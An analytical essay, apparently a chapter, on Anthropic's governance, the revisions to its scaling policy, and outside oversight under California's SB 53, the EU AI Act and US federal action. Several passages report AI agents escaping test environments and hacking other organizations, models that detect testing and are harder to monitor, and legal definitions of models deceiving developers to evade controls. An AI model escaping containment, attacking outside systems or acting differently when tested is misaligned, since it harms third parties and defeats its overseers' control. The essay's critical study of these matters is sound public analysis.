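In an ordinary company, directors answer to the shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

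This status lets directors put the public first but gives them little incentive to do so. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. This leaves out members of the public who fear a dangerous model.

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. The Trust now elects four of the seven directors.

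Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Zinner (2026), citing the company's final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The self-appointment that bothered Perrow has moved from the board to the Trust. This is an improvement because trustees do not get richer when a model sells well. But people an AI disaster might harm have no more say in choosing the trustees than Millstone's neighbors had in choosing Northeast's board.

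The trustees' expertise has also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Of those five, only the health executive Neil Buddy Shah was still a trustee in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a background in AI safety have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to learn whether a model is dangerous.

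### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. It expected trustees to agree to most changes, but it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduces the thresholds from the company's charter before it went public, including one route that required 85 percent of the general voting power. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to end the Trust a "kill switch".

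The public share sale in November 2026 gave the seven co-founders much more control:

| Group | General shareholder vote | Directors it can elect | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four | None |
| Co-founders | 50.1% through one special share | Three | About 240 million ordinary shares each |
| All holders of ordinary shares | 49.9% | None without the founders | Full |
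| Amazon and Google | None | None | 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock |

If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiration date.

Employees received shares that carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, people with a great deal of money at stake can overturn an arrangement that lets people with none choose most of the directors.

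The founders' special share was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It should protect them from the kind of demand for returns that BP's executives passed down to Texas City, but it does nothing to protect the public from the founders. At the offering price of $83, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. Money is also not the only interest that matters, since Sagan found officers hiding bad news where there was hardly any profit to protect. A founder who had given everything away might still want Anthropic to lead the field.

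Nobody has reported the founders overruling the trustees, or the trustees trying to stop the founders. But the trustees could find, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, that legal authority over a chief executive gives them little power if staff and investors side with him.

### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models gained more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

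In the April 2026 version, the company wrote that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought them appropriate. This is a large change, because a company is free to stop without any policy, just as BP was free to postpone the startup at Texas City.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, removed the general promise. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development, which applies only if Anthropic judges that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

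Anthropic keeps a public log of the revisions and its reasons for them:

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed tests, after it had missed a deadline by three days |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons and splits the one for AI research | To clarify which abilities require stronger safeguards |
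| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Described only as a minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and adds safety roadmaps and risk reports | The industry had not agreed on the risks, and pausing alone might make the world less safe |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more precisely and mentions the freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
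| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None given in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat more closely |

Some of these revisions make the company easier to hold to account. The risk reports provide a dated record, and version 3.2 gives people without a financial stake some control over who reviews the reports. Anthropic also expanded its channels for staff to report policy violations and updated its rules against retaliation, protections of a kind that engineers at Millstone largely lacked.

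The timing of other revisions is less reassuring. The change in version 2.2 came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it dropped the promise to pause, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.1 then defined that threshold as a doubling of overall AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. Models will probably take longer to double overall progress than to double productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic said the change only clarified what it had meant.

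The company therefore loosened or clarified several requirements just as they might have begun to become a burden. A sincere company might do the same, because people often discover a rule's flaws only when they try to apply it. NASA's engineers also had technical reasons each time they reclassified damage to the O-rings as acceptable.

The Trust also had limited control over the decision to drop the promise. Version 2 of the policy required the board's approval for changes, but only consultation with the trustees. The Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until two months after the rewrite.

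### The argument from competition

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument against the old promise was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

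The argument against pausing is strong, since a company that pauses may lose the customers, staff and influence it hoped to use to improve the industry's habits. But it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and on its own releases not making them hurry. OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic, and if every developer accepts it, none of them will pause.

Competition was also not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise would have meant little if it applied only when pausing had no disadvantages. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken a commitment, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises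 were worth anything. The company's best defense is that it announced the change openly and before it had to pause for any model. This was more honest than FirstEnergy's conduct, but it also means that nobody ever saw whether Anthropic would keep the promise.

Anthropic's growth has made such a promise more expensive to keep. The company raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, and calls that growth a slowdown. If a three-month pause cost Anthropic one quarter of growth at that rate, it would lose about $7.6 billion of revenue in the following quarter alone.

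According to Zinner, the company has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has committed itself to growing. Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares, but suppliers have contracts that specify when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Suppliers may not need to, since managers know the company must pay its bills whatever the trustees think of a model.

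In the short run, however, Anthropic has plenty of money. It had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which added about $117 billion. The total is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. Anthropic could afford to pause for several months, so it cannot easily argue that it must race to stay solvent, though it can still argue that rivals would overtake it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also finds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

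### Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said both companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately".

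Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. It attributed his decision to the pressure to win, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when researchers were testing them. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right. The published charge is also too general to assess with Perrow's four tests of executive failure, as is David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture.

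Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* and Newport both quote the post. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the same month that Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

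Anthropic's leaders state the danger openly, whereas in the earlier cases the hardest thing to prove was that people at the top understood it. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, and one of its senior researchers gave a numerical estimate of the risk and kept his job. Neither Reason's filters nor a cover-up explains why the company continues, because the bad news has reached everyone.

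But this is knowledge of a general danger, as at OpenAI, and Hubinger's figure estimates the risk from AI worldwide, not Anthropic's effect on it. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 10 percent with Anthropic in the race. If it would be 11 percent without the company, Anthropic's part in this terrifying race makes people safer. If it would be 9 percent, Anthropic raises the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. Nobody knows how to measure this difference, and some of the people who say Anthropic reduces the risk own its shares.

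### Leaving or staying

Coxon urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further and urged staff who care about safety to quit, in his post *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026).

Bengio had already argued at a conference in Copenhagen that good people cannot steer these companies. According to his remarks in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, even firms "led by people with goodwill" must match their rivals or disappear, so the only way out is democratic rules that bind every company. If he is right, a conscientious researcher changes little by staying. She may even do harm by making the company's models more useful and reassuring the public that someone careful is in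 charge.

Anthropic's case for staying rests on its original strategy. It argued in 2023 that effective safety research requires building the most capable models, that building them requires commercial success, and that a viable company can start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safeguards. Employees who leave also lose sight of what happens inside the company. The trustees depend on briefings from inside, and the quality of a safety report depends on the people who test the model. If everyone who would object resigns, the company may stop hearing objections.

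The disagreement depends on whether staff can stop a company's plans. Sometimes they can, as when researchers' concerns helped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market in September 2026. Thiokol's engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch. Galatis's evidence about Millstone mattered only when it reached regulators and the press, but he could collect it because he still worked there.

This history suggests that staying does the most good for people who test models or can document a danger, provided someone outside the company has the power to act on what they find. People whose work mainly makes the models more capable have a weaker excuse for staying. Coxon's departure got more public attention than most internal memos will, but a second or third resignation will probably get less. Companies could also replace a few researchers quickly, whereas a large, coordinated departure would be harder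 to absorb and a better test of Bengio's advice.

### Sincere managers or self-appointed judges

One explanation of Anthropic's record is that its managers are committed to safety but trade it against output because rivals force them to. This is Reason's conflict between production and protection, with the pressure coming from competition instead of a budget set in London. It explains why the company warns of catastrophe while raising money to build larger models, and why it kept adding reports and reviews even as it dropped the promise to stop.

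The other explanation, which is closer to Perrow's, is that the people who control Anthropic and profit from it also decide what counts as safe enough. They write the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and decide whether the company is far enough ahead to slow down. They need not be cynical, because someone with $20 billion in shares and a sincere belief that the world needs Anthropic at the front can easily conclude that a requirement was badly worded.

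Both explanations predict that Anthropic will keep developing AI while its rivals do, but they differ on what happens if the competition eases. If the company gained a clear lead, or if all the leading developers agreed to a common limit, managers who had been racing reluctantly should slow down, even at a cost of billions. Managers protecting their own position would tend to conclude that the lead was too small or that the limit addressed the wrong risk. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay comes close to testing this, but the company judges its own lead. The result wouldn't mean much unless outside evaluators made that judgment.

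A voluntary delay would be useful evidence that Anthropic's structure can resist profit. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026, but that does not count because the Commerce Department forced it to.

Until the competition eases, researchers can compare when Anthropic revises its thresholds with when its models approach them. Honest corrections should sometimes make a requirement stricter just before an important launch. If nearly all the revisions make it looser, Perrow's explanation becomes much more likely. The trustees could also request an outside review of the next risk report and ask the reviewers whether they would have set the same threshold.

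## AI safety laws in California and the European Union: checks from outside

Perrow did not trust companies to reform themselves, so he turned to regulation, lawsuits and smaller organizations. California and the European Union have since passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These laws apply whether or not the companies agree, whereas OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees have only the powers the companies gave them.

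### A safety plan of the company's choosing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

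The law lists these topics, but it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 53* (2025). A company can choose weak safeguards and still comply. It can also weaken them later, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to follow the framework still matters, because a company that ignores its own safety policy now breaks the law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of doing this when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes the claim, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

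This kind of law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because their lawyers would prefer a vague commitment to a precise one. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons and nobody has shown that the law played a part.

### Warnings that must reach the directors

SB 53 is stronger in protecting staff who give warnings. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

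Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This will make it harder for directors to say a warning never reached them. They could still say they did not believe it, so the records would be better evidence that directors were warned than that they understood the warning.

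The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. George Galatis discovered the problem with Millstone's fuel pool while ordering a part, and an AI engineer who comes across a danger in the same way might not qualify. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

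### What counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
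- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

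In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. OpenAI made its incident public, though it may not have been legally required to report it. According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the incident had triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois.

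The definition leaves out most near misses, which Reason considered one of the best sources of warning. Regulators may therefore hear about a failure only after someone has died.

OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A review that needs the company's consent can therefore leave out what its leaders knew and when, facts that would show whether there was an executive failure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation and does not need OpenAI's permission to ask about these facts.

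Companies' reports to the state stay mostly secret. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymous summary each year. Details that would help hackers should stay private, but so few companies are large enough to matter that an anonymous summary may have to omit almost everything of interest. By contrast, Sagan found the false alarms of 1962 because he could eventually read the log books as well as the official reports.

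### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it has been able to use against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the sale of a model in the EU or order it off the market.

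The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* explains. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* covers both intentional and negligent breaches, so executives can't protect the company by arranging not to hear bad news. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying misleading information, as FirstEnergy did to delay the inspection at Davis-Besse.

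The first test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, and Reuters also carried the story. Stanciuc (2026) added in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies.

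The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers were contesting what the Act covers. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. The Act is probably better read as requiring a company that already sells powerful models in Europe to also control the risks of developing them, but no court has decided this.

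### Eight minutes of revenue

At Millstone, the fine for harassing an engineer equaled about half a day's savings. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in about $127,000 a minute, or $1 million in about eight minutes.

| Law | Largest fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
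| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 24 minutes |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days of the previous year's revenue |

The New York figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and lets its regulators write new rules, whereas in California the legislature would have to change the law.

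The European fine is much larger, but it shrinks relative to current revenue when a company grows quickly, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic's revenue kept rising by 45 percent a quarter, each year's revenue would be 4.4 times that of the year before. The maximum fine would then equal about two and a half days of current revenue instead of 11.

In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have allowed larger fines, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. SB 1047 would also have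 required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

A company that breaks the law can lose customers as well as face fines. The NRC's power to keep the Millstone nuclear plant closed mattered far more than its fines, and the nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to take a model off the market. California has no such power under SB 53. Neither law fines individual executives, and Britain's corporate manslaughter law had the same weakness.

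Lawsuits could do some of what the fines cannot. At Millstone they were most useful for opening the company's files. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's rules on incidents and catastrophic-risk frameworks, so people a model might harm depend on him to act. By contrast, another new California law, SB 1119, lets children, or parents on their behalf, sue if a breach of its companion chatbot rules causes the child actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

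### Who pays, staffs and lobbies the authorities

Perrow thought the nuclear industry had weakened its regulator through fees and through Congress. Neither of the new authorities depends on fees, since SB 53 charges developers none and the EU's budget funds the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

Staffing is more of a concern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists 13 writers and five advisers. Since working on it, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the state working group that recommended the approach behind SB 53, and he now works at Anthropic.

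These moves do not show that anyone slanted the advice. Few people understand both frontier AI and government, and a regulator without experts would repeat the NRC's experience at Davis-Besse, where an inspector did not understand the significance of rust. But AI companies can pay far more than a state agency, so they will usually hire the people both want. An official who hopes to work for a company later also has a reason to be lenient with it. Waiting periods before such moves and salaries closer to the industry's would help.

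The evidence of lobbying is stronger. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote a milder one, SB 53, and a committee that deliberates in secret weakened it further. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so the industry was not united.

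In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by extending it to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would close much of the gap that the summer's incidents revealed.

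Sceptics thought OpenAI made the request for publicity, to get credit for restraining its own frighteningly capable models. A large company may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can hardly afford to follow, though that suspicion is weaker here because most of SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The proposal is good, and that matters more than OpenAI's motives. A better test of the company's sincerity would be its response to a proposal it dislikes, such as compulsory audits that cover what its executives knew.

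Other companies' behavior gives some reason for doubt. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. WilmerHale reports that top AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation over government oversight. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could cancel the law, much as it repealed the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999.

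### Federal power without published rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, a Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

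The withdrawal was a much stronger sanction than anything in SB 53. Anthropic's revenue that spring was about $127 million a day, judging by its growth in the next quarter. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic only a tenth of that, it lost almost $13 million a day, about 13 times California's maximum fine.

Perrow counted the heads of government among his elites and did not assume that they would use their power for safety, so this may not be the strong regulator he wanted. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them. Companies therefore have a strong reason to please officials, which may have little to do with making their models safer. The most useful evidence would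 be the test results officials had on June 12, along with any case of another company's model performing just as badly and staying on sale.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Perrow blamed the NRC's retreat in the 1990s on a senator who controlled its budget, so the people AI companies help elect matter as much as the officials who enforce the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

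After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly despite having more money, and that pro-safety groups had done well. In its view, AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

This counts against a simple version of Perrow's argument, in which the industry buys the regulator it wants. But campaign money can also influence legislators who never face a well-funded opponent, because they know one could appear. Election results would not show this influence, but researchers could look for it by comparing legislators' votes on AI bills before and after the groups began spending in neighboring districts.

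The pro-safety side also relied on money from Anthropic, a company it wants the government to regulate. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules, but rules close to its existing practice would cost it less than they would cost its rivals. Mission Local reported that Wiener, who was running for Congress, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has shown that this support softened his views. He had written the stricter bill first, and in September he joined a call to slow down AI development. Still, voters worried about AI had few well-funded advocates without some connection to the industry.

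### More developers or fewer

Perrow's other remedy was to break up concentrations of power and danger. His argument works well for a chemical plant, because an accident at a plant holding half as much poison would release a smaller cloud. Whether it works for AI depends on the kind of harm.

If each developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and failures are independent, having five developers instead of one raises the chance of at least one failure to about 9.6 percent. If the damage depends on how many people use the product, as it did with OpenAI's flattering update, a failure at one of five developers with equal numbers of users would do a fifth as much harm. The expected total harm would be about the same, but no single failure would reach everyone, which is the benefit Perrow had in mind.

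But if a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, dividing the customers among five companies would make a catastrophe almost five times as likely without making it any smaller. Competition might also push each company's risk above 2 percent.

A larger number of developers would also be harder to regulate. SB 53's civil penalties for breaking its safety rules apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model and fail to report an accident without facing these penalties. California's legislators wrote in the Act that smaller companies might someday pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need further laws.

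A single dominant developer would also be dangerous because it would have enormous influence over government, and few outsiders would have the skill or equipment to check its claims about its models. Competing developers can at least expose one another's mistakes and hire one another's unhappy employees. Perrow's case for dispersing political power therefore still applies to AI, even where his case for dispersing the hazard does not.

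### The lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026, the conflict between those two aims reached a federal court in California. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together so that safety work could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies illegally agreed to compete less, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less.

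The subscribers object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety. His argument is close to Perrow's view of elites. The concern is serious because companies that can agree to slow down for safety can also agree to raise prices or keep out a newcomer, and they could describe both as safety measures.

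The companies' leaders also have a serious point when each says their company cannot safely stop alone. An agreement between the companies would remove that excuse. If the law forbids such an agreement, it preserves the race that Maas and Bengio thought would push safety aside.

American courts have not been sympathetic to safety as a defense for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

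The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day may not have promised each other anything, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months later. Private messages between the companies would show whether anyone set a common pace and whether the executives talked more about danger or money.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

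A public limit on all developers would avoid most of this conflict. If a regulator decided when training must pause, rivals would not have to agree among themselves, and no company would fall behind domestic competitors by obeying. Developers abroad could still continue training, so the limit would work best as part of an international agreement. Lobbyists would also have a strong incentive to influence the regulator, so it would need to publish its standards and the reasons for each decision.

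Governments can also reduce the danger without changing the number of companies. They could require developers to test models with dangerous hacking skills only on computers with no physical connection to the internet, which would be the equivalent of Perrow's separate site for a reactor's fuel pool. This would make some tests less realistic and would not affect models already on sale, but it would limit how far a failure could spread.
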